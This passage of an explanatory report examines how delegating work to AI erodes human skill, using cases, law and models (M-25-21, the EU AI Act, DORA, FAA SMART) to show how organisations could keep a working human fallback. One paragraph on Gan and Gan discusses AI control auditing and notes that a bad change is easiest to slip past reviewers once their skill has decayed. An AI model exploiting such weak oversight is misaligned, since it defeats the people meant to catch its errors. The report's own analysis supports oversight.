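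The evidence is limited to one firm, and the 2018 paper relies mainly on three people who had used both systems. The 2023 paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, but nobody tested the accountants before or after. The poor choice of replacement also caused some of the trouble, since even an expert would have needed much longer to do the work in Excel. Still, the missing entries and the consultants' repairs are hard to explain without a loss of knowledge.

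It is less clear whether the firm should have kept the skill all along. AccComp's accounting manager valued the regained competence but told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that doing fixed-asset work manually left the firm almost no profit on it, and the manager still favored automation. The firm later tried to automate the repetitive parts again while keeping its accountants trained, which seems a sensible compromise for people who have to answer for the results.

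### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank bring people back

Customer service has produced the best-known reversals of AI job cuts. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for flexible remote work so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant, which still handled most enquiries.

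In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced the number of calls, but the finance workers' union said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank admitted that the jobs were not redundant, apologised, and let the employees choose whether to stay.

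Both companies could change course quickly because they still had people answering customers, and so had working procedures and colleagues who could train newcomers. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within about a month and could offer the jobs to the same people, who had had little time to get out of practice. Klarna needed new recruits, but many people have done customer service work, and a newcomer can learn a company's products in weeks. Neither company has published figures comparing service before the cuts with service after the reversal.

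Taking work back would be harder in an occupation that takes years to learn, or if every employer had automated at the same time. An employer that gives up a skill can hire for it again only while others still use it. Klarna could hire workers whom other companies had trained, and the US Navy could turn to merchant marine schools for people who still taught the sextant.

It is uncertain how common such reversals are. The research firm Gartner predicted in February 2026 that, by 2027, half the companies that had cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire people for similar work, often under different job titles. But in a Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, only about 20 percent had reduced staff because of AI. If half of that group rehired, about one company in ten would have cut jobs and then reversed the cuts. Rehiring is also weak evidence of lost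 skill, since a company may rehire because its AI disappointed customers or because business grew.

### Skills that people never learn

Two accountants at AccComp struggled in 2015, but only one had lost a skill. That accountant had managed fixed assets by hand before the program arrived and had forgotten how over the years. The other had never done the work without the program and was learning it for the first time.

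*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates people who are using a skill they already have from people who are still forming one. The difference matters more as AI spreads, because each year's new employees are more likely to have started work with it. The distinction applies to a person in a particular field, so a programmer with twenty years' experience is a beginner with an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). The paper warns that data on how professionals use AI mostly cover people who already have their skills, and can't be used to tell who is learning what.

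Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers working with Anthropic, tested learning directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library that lets a program handle several operations at once. They randomly assigned half to complete coding tasks with an AI assistant and half to work without one. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

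Programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, against 67 percent for those who had not. They had finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code does not work. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them much of what the quiz covered.

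Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Programmers who let it write the code or fix their errors typically scored below 40 percent. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts, typically scored 65 percent or more, close to the average without AI. The researchers did not assign these habits, though, so more curious or more able programmers may have chosen to ask for explanations and would have done well anyway.

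The experiment covered one short session, with the quiz immediately afterwards. A programmer who used the library every day for a year might catch up, with or without AI. But the result is worrying for delegation because people need debugging skills to supervise code that an AI has written. People who never learn to debug may have the authority to reject the code but struggle to tell when they should.

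AI can also help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on several quality measures than doctors who trained without it. The study covers only six doctors. A plausible reason for the different results is that a coding assistant can complete the whole exercise, while a trainee using detection software still handles the camera and examines the growths it marks, and so gets both practice and feedback.

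An organisation may also find it harder to notice that someone never learned a skill than that someone has lost one. When a person loses a skill, others can compare their current results with earlier ones. A newcomer has no earlier results, and good work done with AI looks much the same whether or not the person understands it. Training people to do the work by hand first would at least give each of them a baseline score.

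### Speed, detection and the cost of recovery

The cases don't establish a single rate at which people lose skills. Polish doctors found fewer adenomas within about three months, but that may have been a change in attention rather than a loss of skill. The AccComp accountants lost far more skill, but nobody checked for seven years, so it is unknown when they lost it. Tests of pilots suggest that mental skills fade before physical ones, and the accountants' work was entirely mental. Setting a safe interval between checks therefore requires testing people in the job concerned.

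The people affected were often not the first to see the problem. Outsiders raised the alarm at AccComp, and researchers in Poland found the problem using six months of colonoscopy records. Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre for research on combining human and artificial intelligence, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". Commonwealth Bank's staff noticed within weeks, but their problem was too many calls, which is much easier to see than a slow decline in judgment.

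Recovery was easier where somebody could still do the work. Commonwealth Bank recovered in a month and had to apologize, while AccComp was still rebuilding its skills after two years. If five AccComp accountants had each spent two days a year preparing a report by hand, it would have taken 70 working days over seven years, about a third of one person's working year. The practice might not have kept them fast, but they would probably have discovered the missing entries before the tax agency did.

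## Legal rules for stopping or replacing an AI system

The managers of AccComp, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank changed course by choice. Governments have begun to write rules that can force an organisation to stop using an AI system or to prepare to leave one. Most of these rules cover how to stop the system, but few cover who does its work afterwards.

That gap matters little when the work can wait. If an AI company stopped training a new model for eleven days because of a safety problem, it would lose eleven days of research, but nobody would have to do the training another way in the meantime. A benefits office that switched off its software for eleven days would still have to process every application that arrived.

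### A deadline for US federal agencies

On April 3, 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave US federal agencies a year to put safeguards around their riskiest AI or stop using it. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), does not cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the safeguards.

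The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even if a person reviews the decision. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it, write an impact assessment, and have someone who did not help develop the system review the assessment. The agency then has to monitor the system, train its operators, arrange human oversight, and, when appropriate, give people a way to appeal. It also needs a fail-safe where practicable. If a high-impact use did not meet these requirements by April 3, 2026, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

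Stopping is the default under M-25-21, because an agency that does nothing loses its permission to use the AI system. Whoever wants to keep the system has to act, and state sunset laws shift the burden in the same way. Under most other rules, someone has to discover a violation and then order the agency to stop.

The default is weaker than the one in Texas, though, because a federal AI system keeps running until somebody turns it off, whereas a Texas agency is abolished unless a bill renews it. The agency that wants to use the system also decides whether it is high-impact and whether it complies. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so people who lose a benefit because of a noncompliant system cannot use the memorandum to challenge the decision in court.

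An agency can also keep a system running lawfully without meeting every requirement. According to OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the federal personnel office, the agency can document that a use is not really high-impact, or its chief AI officer can waive particular requirements. A waiver needs a written finding that meeting the requirement would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify it every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The National Archives is stricter and allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them.

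A waiver for critical operations makes sense, because stopping a system that nobody can replace might do more harm than running it without an impact assessment. But this gives an agency with no fallback the best case for a waiver. OMB could have required such an agency to rebuild its fallback while the waiver lasted, but did not. Operators have to learn how to interpret the system's output and act on it, but none of the minimum practices requires an agency to keep people who can do the work without the AI. The memorandum doesn't define "safely", so each agency must decide what should happen to the work after a shutdown.

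### What agencies did at the deadline

MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that, shortly before the deadline, the FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

After April 3, reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every noncompliant use. NASA also said it had removed noncompliant uses, but its public inventory showed that its one remaining high-impact use still lacked an independent review. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and either retired four others or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage.

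Other agencies reclassified systems instead of changing them. The Department of Energy relabeled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These may have been reasonable corrections, since a tool that drafts emails is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. FedScoop found that few agencies were using waivers. The Department of Energy had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not classify the tool as high-impact. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had published no update and did not reply.

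FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes changes that Homeland Security made to its inventory in late July. The department has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader, which had been operational since September 2025, back to "pilot" and deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading a tool that identifies travellers. ICE also retired two high-impact tools: a résumé screener that it had introduced in January, and the "Hurricane Score", which rated from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while their immigration case was pending.

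The deadline therefore led agencies to publish previously unpublished details and withdraw at least a few systems. But several missed the date by months with no visible consequence, and most of the evidence of compliance comes from the agencies themselves. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, so they had about two years to prepare.

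FedScoop's reports don't describe how staff did the work after agencies withdrew the systems. ICE first used the Hurricane Score in February 2019, so officers who joined later may never have judged the risk of absconding without it. If ICE had compared officers' unaided judgments with the scores before retiring the tool, it would have learned whether the officers needed training. The problem is smaller for the AI that helps Veterans Affairs doctors review colonoscopies, because the doctors still do the examinations themselves. The Polish study suggests that they might find fewer growths for a while if the department had to switch the AI off.

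### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is about the people who watch over a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the current text. The company that supplies the system must design it so that its overseers can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
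- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These provisions cover authority well and competence in part, but they do not by themselves require anyone to be able to do the system's work. Another article of the Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this means competence to oversee the system. The idea of a "safe state" is useful for a robot arm, which can stop moving without hurting anybody. Software that assesses benefit claims can also halt safely in a technical sense, but the claimants still need their money.

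Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their face or another physical feature. The organisation generally cannot act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Checking each match gives those people regular practice and some chance of noticing if the system gets worse. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate.

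For most systems, the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may achieve less. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An overseer who knows about automation bias may still approve nearly everything if the employer allows only thirty seconds per file, and the supplier can do little about that time limit.

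Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 was due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2, 2026, but will now apply to them from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

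The rules are more lenient for systems already in use. A supplier that sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. AI suppliers often update their products, so many will lose this exemption fairly soon. But the exemption favours the systems organisations have depended on longest, where the staff who remember the old way of working are most likely to have left.

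The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations had to ensure that people working with AI knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators wanted to spare small firms the cost. This is understandable for a shop that uses a chatbot, but harder to justify when staff are supposed to overrule a high-risk system.

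### Exit plans for banks

Financial law comes closest to requiring a fallback. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function.

Before a bank signs a contract for an outside company's AI to screen card payments for fraud, it must decide whether fraud screening is critical, check whether it could easily replace the supplier, and weigh the alternatives. The contract must let the bank end the arrangement in certain circumstances and recover its data in an accessible format. It must also provide a transition period. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) explains that the supplier keeps working during this period while the bank moves to another supplier or takes the service in-house.

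The bank then writes an exit plan. It has to identify alternatives and work out how to transfer the service and the data securely, without disrupting its business, breaking financial rules or giving customers worse service. According to DLA Piper's *New ECB Guidelines on Outsourcing Cloud Services*, the European Central Bank (ECB) said in a draft guide that it was best practice to list the main milestones, the tasks and skills involved, and the likely time and cost. Listing the skills is especially useful, because a bank may discover that it no longer employs anyone with them.

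The bank must also review the plan periodically and test it "sufficiently". More detailed rules, which Orbiq summarises, call for realistic scenarios and tests that consider long, unforeseen interruptions. DORA sets no minimum frequency and adjusts the duty to a firm's size and risk, so some firms may only discuss the plan in a meeting. Such a discussion could reveal a missing contract clause, but not whether a second supplier's system works with the bank's data.

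A timed rehearsal is more informative. If the invented bank needs nine months to choose, connect and check a new system, but its contract provides only six months of transition, it will have no automated screening for three months. If the old system flagged 3,000 payments a day and an analyst can check 100, the bank will need 30 analysts to review as many payments, and they will still need a way to choose which ones.

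As a last resort, supervisors can also order firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service or end the contract. They must first consider whether this would endanger the firms' operations, and they must give the firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. M-25-21 does not similarly require that the deadline for stopping allow enough time to replace the work.

### Whether a bank could really leave

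*A Practitioner's Guide to IT Outsourcing*, from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, cites an analysis in which about 82 percent of critical or important outsourcing arrangements were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95 percent were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house, so both options were difficult or impossible for nearly four out of five critical or important arrangements. "Difficult" may only mean expensive and slow, and the figures cover outsourcing in general rather than AI.

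Before DORA applied, an ECB investigation found that more than 10 percent of banks' outsourcing contracts fell short of regulatory requirements and that banks had not audited 60 percent of those, according to A&O Shearman's *Outsourcing on the rise*. DORA should have improved this, but supervisors do not appear to have published results from tests of exit plans, so it is hard to know how many of those plans would work.

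Failures involving third parties caused almost a third of the major technology incidents that financial firms reported in 2025, according to PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality*. ECB Banking Supervision warns that banks buy their critical services from a small number of outside companies. If one of these companies failed, many banks would try to use their exit plans at the same time, and the remaining suppliers might not have the capacity to serve them all. Each plan could look sound on its own because it assumes only one bank is leaving.

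How easily a bank could leave an AI supplier depends on what it buys. ECB Banking Supervision (2025) looked at banks that use AI for credit scoring and fraud detection, and found that most had built their models in-house but ran them on a cloud company's computers. Such a bank has the model and probably still employs people who understand it. It could move to another cloud company with a good deal of work, but if that company were also American, the bank would have to move again to stop using American providers altogether. In a separate review of banks' risks, ECB Banking Supervision (2025) warns that geopolitical tensions could interrupt services from outside the EU.

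A bank that rents the model itself is in a weaker position, because DORA entitles the bank to its data but the model stays with the supplier. Connecting another supplier's model might take only weeks, but the bank would then have to find out where the new model makes mistakes, set new thresholds for rejecting payments, and satisfy its supervisors that the results are fair. It could do much of this in advance by sending a small share of its cases to a second supplier every month and comparing the answers.

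Even a good exit plan mainly protects a bank against losing a supplier. It may not help if the bank comes to distrust AI for the task, for instance because every available model treats self-employed borrowers unfairly. Switching to another AI company would not fix this, so the bank would need loan officers who can assess applications themselves. DORA lets a bank plan to take the work in-house, but that can mean just running similar software on its own computers.

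### Expiry dates in AI law

Some AI laws have expiry dates, but what would lapse differs from law to law. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024, makes companies responsible for what their generative AI tells consumers and requires some of them to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI. Legislators set it to expire on May 1, 2025, then extended it to July 1, 2027. In the same session they limited the disclosure duty to fewer situations, so the expiry date seems to have prompted them to reconsider some of the law.

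Utah's expiration date, however, applies to the law and not to the delegation. If the legislature did nothing, the law would lapse and companies would go on using AI with fewer obligations. The date is a sensible way to make lawmakers revisit an early rule, but it doesn't make a company reconsider whether it should have handed over the work.

The Act also created a program that lets a company ask the state to relax particular rules while it tests an AI product, for up to twelve months with one possible twelve-month extension. In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement that let the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. When an agreement like this ends, the ordinary rules apply again and the company has to justify continuing. Patients can still get renewals from their own doctors, but they would lose this fallback if the test grew large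 enough for clinics to stop setting aside time for renewals.

The EU is planning regulatory sandboxes, test programs in which companies develop AI under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. According to the law firm VdA, member states now have until August 2, 2027 to set them up.

| Time limit | What ends | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 deadline, April 2026 | A federal agency's permission to use noncompliant high-impact AI | The agency must stop using it |
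| Utah test agreement, twelve months | A company's exemption from particular rules | The ordinary rules apply again |
| Utah's AI law, July 2027 | Rules for companies that use AI | Companies keep using AI under fewer rules |
| Federal Chief AI Officer Council, April 2030 | The body that coordinates agencies' use of AI | Agencies keep using AI without the council |

The last row comes from M-25-21, which dissolves the council after five years unless OMB's director extends it. The memorandum sets time limits on both an agency's use of AI and one of the bodies meant to coordinate that use.

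A time limit on a test works best when the company must report results before asking for more time and the old service is still running when the test ends. Twelve months is short enough that few people will have lost their skills or left. After several extensions, the regulator may be in the same position as the director of the invented housing office, who had the right to cancel but had nobody to do the work.

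### The FAA's air traffic tool

The FAA is testing an AI system for work that would be hard to go without. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) predicts weather, traffic and other conditions from a few hours to six months ahead. It looks for places where planned flights would conflict, so that managers can adjust routes and schedules early and reduce delays. Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that the first demonstration would cover aircraft cruising at 24,000 feet and above.

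On October 9, 2026, 25 Democratic members of Congress asked the FAA and the Department of Transportation to pause SMART, which was then in initial evaluation in the Washington, D.C., area. They complained of an "egregious lack of transparency" about its safety evaluations and testing (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Must Pause Use of AI-Based SMART ATC System, Lawmakers Say*). They also said that air traffic controllers and their union had not been involved in its design, testing or training, and asked who would be accountable if it contributed to a dangerous situation.

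The closest the FAA has come to describing a fallback is saying that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. This is an important safeguard because controllers practise the most urgent part of the job every day, so they could still direct aircraft already in the air if SMART failed. But it doesn't cover the planning that SMART is meant to improve. Somebody would still have to decide how many flights to send through a storm-hit region and which ones to delay.

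Going back should be fairly easy at this early stage, since traffic managers were doing that planning with older tools only months ago. It could become much harder if the FAA and the airlines start building schedules around SMART's forecasts. Suppose a region can safely handle 100 flights an hour with the older tools and 110 with SMART. If airlines schedule 110 and the FAA then switches SMART off, ten flights an hour have to wait or take another route, and after six hours the backlog is 60 flights. Delaying flights is workable but costly, and it requires managers who can quickly decide which flights to hold, at a time when the country is already short of controllers.

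M-25-21 presumes that AI in traffic control systems is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions. The FAA would have to meet the minimum practices, obtain a waiver, or document why SMART does not qualify, perhaps by arguing that a planning tool only advises people. The U.S. Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026) requires the department's agencies to retire AI that is no longer suitable and to state how long any waiver will last. It does not require them to keep an older method available. The policy leaves approval of the FAA's uses to be delegated separately because the FAA has independent legal powers. The published copy has a placeholder where the effective date should be.

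The FAA could address much of the lawmakers' concern by publishing how many flights each region can handle without SMART, and who would do the planning if SMART were off. It could also notify the airlines, switch the system off for a few hours on a quiet day, and measure how long managers take to produce a workable plan with the older tools. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the managers were getting slower.

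## How much human practice would keep delegation to AI reversible

Testing traffic managers every few months would show whether they were getting slower, but not how much practice they need to stay fast. In 2026 researchers published three mathematical models relevant to this question. The numbers in the models are mostly invented or loosely estimated, so the models are most useful for showing what an employer would have to find out.

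### A formula for the minimum share

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, gives a formula for the share of cases people must work themselves to keep their skill steady. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) introduced the equation behind it in *Managing the Human Fallback*, a study of how firms divide work between employees and AI. The formula has four quantities:

- h, the share of cases that people work themselves instead of approving the AI's answer
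- π, the share of cases in which the AI fails
- φ, how fast people learn
- γ, how fast they forget.

In this model, people learn when they work a case on which the AI fails, so they gain skill at the rate φπh. They lose skill on the cases they leave to the AI, at the rate γ(1 − h). Their skill holds steady or grows if

φπh ≥ γ(1 − h).

Collecting the terms in h on one side gives h(φπ + γ) ≥ γ, so the minimum share is

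h = γ / (φπ + γ).

Suppose φ is 1 and γ is 0.1. If the AI fails in 10 percent of cases, the minimum is 0.1 / 0.2, or 50 percent. If it fails in only 1 percent, the minimum is 0.1 / 0.11, or 91 percent. A more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they have to work more cases to get the same practice.

Caseworkers in the invented housing office would have to assess 200 of the 400 monthly applications themselves with the less reliable system and 364 with the more reliable one, at which point the office would hardly be delegating. Bauer's estimates for real occupations are similarly high, at 75 percent for software development and auditing and 92 percent for radiology, where the AI fails least often.

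### What people learn when the AI is right

These shares are so high because people in the model learn nothing from a case the AI would have got right. That assumption is hard to believe. Radiologists learned to read scans long before AI existed, and one who reads a scan unaided and later sees the biopsy result gets useful practice whether or not software would have found the tumour.

Bauer also works out what happens if people learn something from checking correct output. Let κ be the amount they learn from a correct output, as a fraction of what they learn from a failure. The π in the formula then becomes π + κ(1 − π). If people learn half as much from a correct output as from a failure, and the AI fails in 1 percent of cases, this expression equals 0.505 and the minimum share is 0.1 / 0.605, or about 17 percent.

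| What correct output teaches, compared with a failure | Minimum share at 10% failures | Minimum share at 1% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 91% |
| A tenth as much | 34% | 48% |
| Half as much | 15% | 17% |
| Just as much | 9% | 9% |

The amount of human practice needed therefore depends far more on κ than on how reliable the AI is. With the better system, the housing office would have to work 364 files a month by hand if κ is 0, but if κ is 0.5 it would have to work only about 66, which one caseworker could do.

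Bauer thinks κ is close to zero, and cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 20 percent when it was wrong. This is good evidence that wrong suggestions mislead people, but it does not measure what people learn from checking right ones. It also has little bearing on people who commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Bauer calls κ the most valuable quantity to measure directly. A hospital could measure it by randomly assigning trainees either to check scans the AI has already marked or to read them unaided first, and then testing everyone without AI.

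Employers may have the least reason to pay for practice just when people especially need it. Singh and colleagues show that a firm concerned only with having a fallback cuts practice as its AI becomes more reliable, because it expects to need the fallback less often.

### A threshold for losing skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, let people decide how much to delegate. Their model follows a group's skill, H, and the share of tasks it delegates, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

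change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D).

In the equation for skill, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. People learn from the tasks they still do, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill learn a little. In the equation for delegation, K is the AI's ability compared with an expert's. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ is how strongly they respond to the difference, not a rate of forgetting here. The last term adds social pressure, so people also delegate more when others do.

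Together the two equations produce the familiar loop in which lost skill leads to more delegation.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's capability (K) was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and less than 0.05 at 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where a small improvement in the AI causes the largest loss of skill.

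That threshold probably depends partly on the starting point. The simulated people begin with skill of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them. In the equations without random variation, a fully skilled group that delegates nothing is stable for any K below 1. Changing the other settings moved the threshold to values between about 0.82 and 0.92.

Park and colleagues reasonably call the threshold a hypothesis. They estimated each forgetting rate from a single comparison, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, and one comparison cannot show whether skill declines gradually or collapses. They estimated K from exam scores, which put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. By that measure AI crossed the threshold years ago, but passing a medical exam is much easier than doing a doctor's job, and they accept that such scores may overstate real competence.

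### One day a week without AI

The same simulation tests rules that make people do some tasks without AI. With K at 0.90, average skill falls from 0.8 to 0.159 if there is no rule, and to 0.305 if people do 20 percent of tasks unaided, or about one day a week. The rule nearly doubles the skill that remains, but people keep only 38 percent of what they started with. This contradicts Park and colleagues' claim that the rule preserves the majority of human capability. To stay above 0.5, the level the researchers treat as resilient, people would have to do 40 percent of tasks themselves.

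They also claim that the loss is practically irreversible, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They write that this result emerges from the mathematics, but much of it comes from two assumptions they built into the model. They multiply learning by H + ε, so a person with no skill learns about 25 times more slowly than a person with half the maximum. They also multiply every change in delegation by D(1 − D), so once people delegate everything, they can't choose to take anything back, even if the AI becomes useless.

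If someone switches the AI off, recovery is slow but quite possible. The paper gives a recovery time of about 78 steps in one place and 2,000 in another. With the values stated for the 2,000-step figure, the equation gives about 92 steps to get from no skill to a skill level of 0.5, which is less than half the length of the simulation. The accountants at AccComp, one of whom had never done the work by hand, were clearly improving after about two years.

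The most practical result is that raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the reported recovery time from 78 steps to 28. In an organisation, ε stands for whatever helps people learn a skill that nobody around them still practises, such as manuals, training courses and retired experts who are willing to teach. Maintaining these resources costs much less than keeping a whole workforce in practice.

### Starting from the errors people must catch

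Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, start from the result an organisation needs rather than from hours of practice. They ask how well people who check work with the help of an automated checker would do if the checker failed.

The organisation first chooses a type of error, the share of those errors its staff must catch unaided, and the share of sound work they may wrongly flag. It can then calculate the sensitivity they need, d′, which measures how far apart sound and faulty work appear to a reviewer, in standard deviations. To catch 90 percent of errors while flagging 5 percent of sound work, reviewers need a d′ of 1.28 + 1.65, or about 2.93. Gan and Gan square this to get 8.56, because the squares from independent sources of evidence add up. In their example, a person without special training supplies 0.25, so the other 8.31 has to come from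 trained skill. A team that catches only half the errors, while still flagging 5 percent of sound work, has 2.46 from trained skill, less than a third of what it needs.

The team also needs enough skill to last until new training takes effect. If it loses 10 percent of its skill each period and training takes four periods to have any effect, it must make four decisions with the skill it already has. A team that starts with a skill of 1 has 0.729 by the fourth decision, so to have 1 left it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or 1.372. To still meet the 90 percent target at the fourth decision, it must start with a skill of 11.4, which is enough to catch about 96 percent of errors on the first day.

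Gan and Gan then simulate organisations that choose how much practice to pay for. Each one tries to minimise the total cost of practice, training and missed errors, and bears the full cost of every error it misses.

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
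| Strongest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker keeps no routine practice. This is reasonable, since its total costs are the lowest of the three, but it leaves the organisation badly exposed when the checker fails. Someone who wanted to slip a bad change past the reviewers would choose that moment. This matters for AI control, a family of safety methods in which people audit a limited number of an AI's outputs in case it is acting against them. Gan and Gan point out that these methods can become less safe as the auditors lose skill, even if the number of audits stays the same.

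Better AI can weaken the reserve, but the savings from it can also cover the cost of a minimum standard. In this example, requiring the organisation with the strongest checker to catch at least half the errors during any interruption raises its costs by about 15 percent. That increase is less than a tenth of what the organisation saves by having the strongest checker instead of the weakest.

An employer can measure most of these quantities. It can plant errors in work that experts have already verified, ask reviewers to find them without the checker, and count false alarms as well as misses. Repeating the test after months of normal work shows how fast people lose skill. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could distinguish a team that catches half the errors from one that catches 90 percent, but it would miss small changes and, like any such test, would cover only errors that somebody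 thought to plant.

Some regulators already set minimums for practice. American nuclear reactor operators must perform an operator's duties on at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months, about 11 percent of full-time hours. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they return, and everyone takes an operating test each year. An employer that uses AI could start similarly, by having people do one case in ten unaided and testing them regularly, and raise the share if they miss the target. None of the three models justifies a more exact figure.

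### Who would organise the practice and pay for it

The simplest proposal is to build practice into how work is assigned. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system that divides tasks between people and AI agents should occasionally give people work that the AI would do more efficiently. For junior staff, the system would track each person's progress and choose tasks slightly beyond their current ability, and the AI would help less as they improved. This would also measure each person's skill during ordinary work. People probably gain more from the practice if they answer before they see the AI's answer. According to Singh and colleagues, Shell already makes early-career employees frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

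Practice would slow the employer's work, and the employer might hesitate to provide it because a trained employee can leave. Singh and colleagues find that this risk can lead a firm to offer less practice than it would if its workers could not leave. If workers care strongly about learning, firms may instead offer practice to attract them, but they then have most reason to offer it to people who are already skilled, so beginners could still get too little.

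Another proposal from AI safety discussions is to test whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI. In a chemical plant, for example, operators would switch off the AI that recommends settings and sorts alarms, but leave the automatic emergency shutdown on. Observers would record how long the operators took to stabilise the plant, how many errors they made, and how many staff had ever practised running the plant without AI. The test would take up staff time and reduce output, so a regulator would probably have to require it. Three days is long enough to include night shifts and tired staff, unlike a two-hour hospital drill, but too short to show whether the plant has enough staff to run without AI for a month. In a dangerous plant, the first tests should be done in a simulator.

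*Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a society-wide Strategic Human Capacity Reserve to preserve the technical skills people need to keep power over critical systems as AI advances. The proposal is still a research programme to work out which threats the reserve should guard against, how to measure the skills and which policies would maintain them. A national reserve would presumably need public money, since a company has little reason to train people for an emergency at another company's power station. Nobody can judge whether the reserve would be worth the money without an estimate of how many people it would need.

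Insurance could put a price on preserved skill. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) describes a professional firm that promises to pay its client a fixed sum if the firm fails to catch an AI's mistake. A firm whose staff can still catch such mistakes expects to pay less often, so it can afford to make this promise when a firm that merely forwards the AI's output cannot. An insurer covers part of the promise and can inspect training logs, practice drills and staff rosters, which clients never see.

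Inspection is essential to the scheme. In Bauer's model, offering more insurance without inspecting anyone does not widen the range of contracts over which a given promise separates skilled firms from unskilled ones. But an insurer acting alone would not inspect, because inspections cost money and, if all firms pay the same rate, would end the overcharging of skilled firms that the insurer profits from. Skilled firms and their clients both benefit from inspections in the model, so Bauer proposes a disclosure or documentation standard that would let anyone who values an inspection buy one from the insurer.

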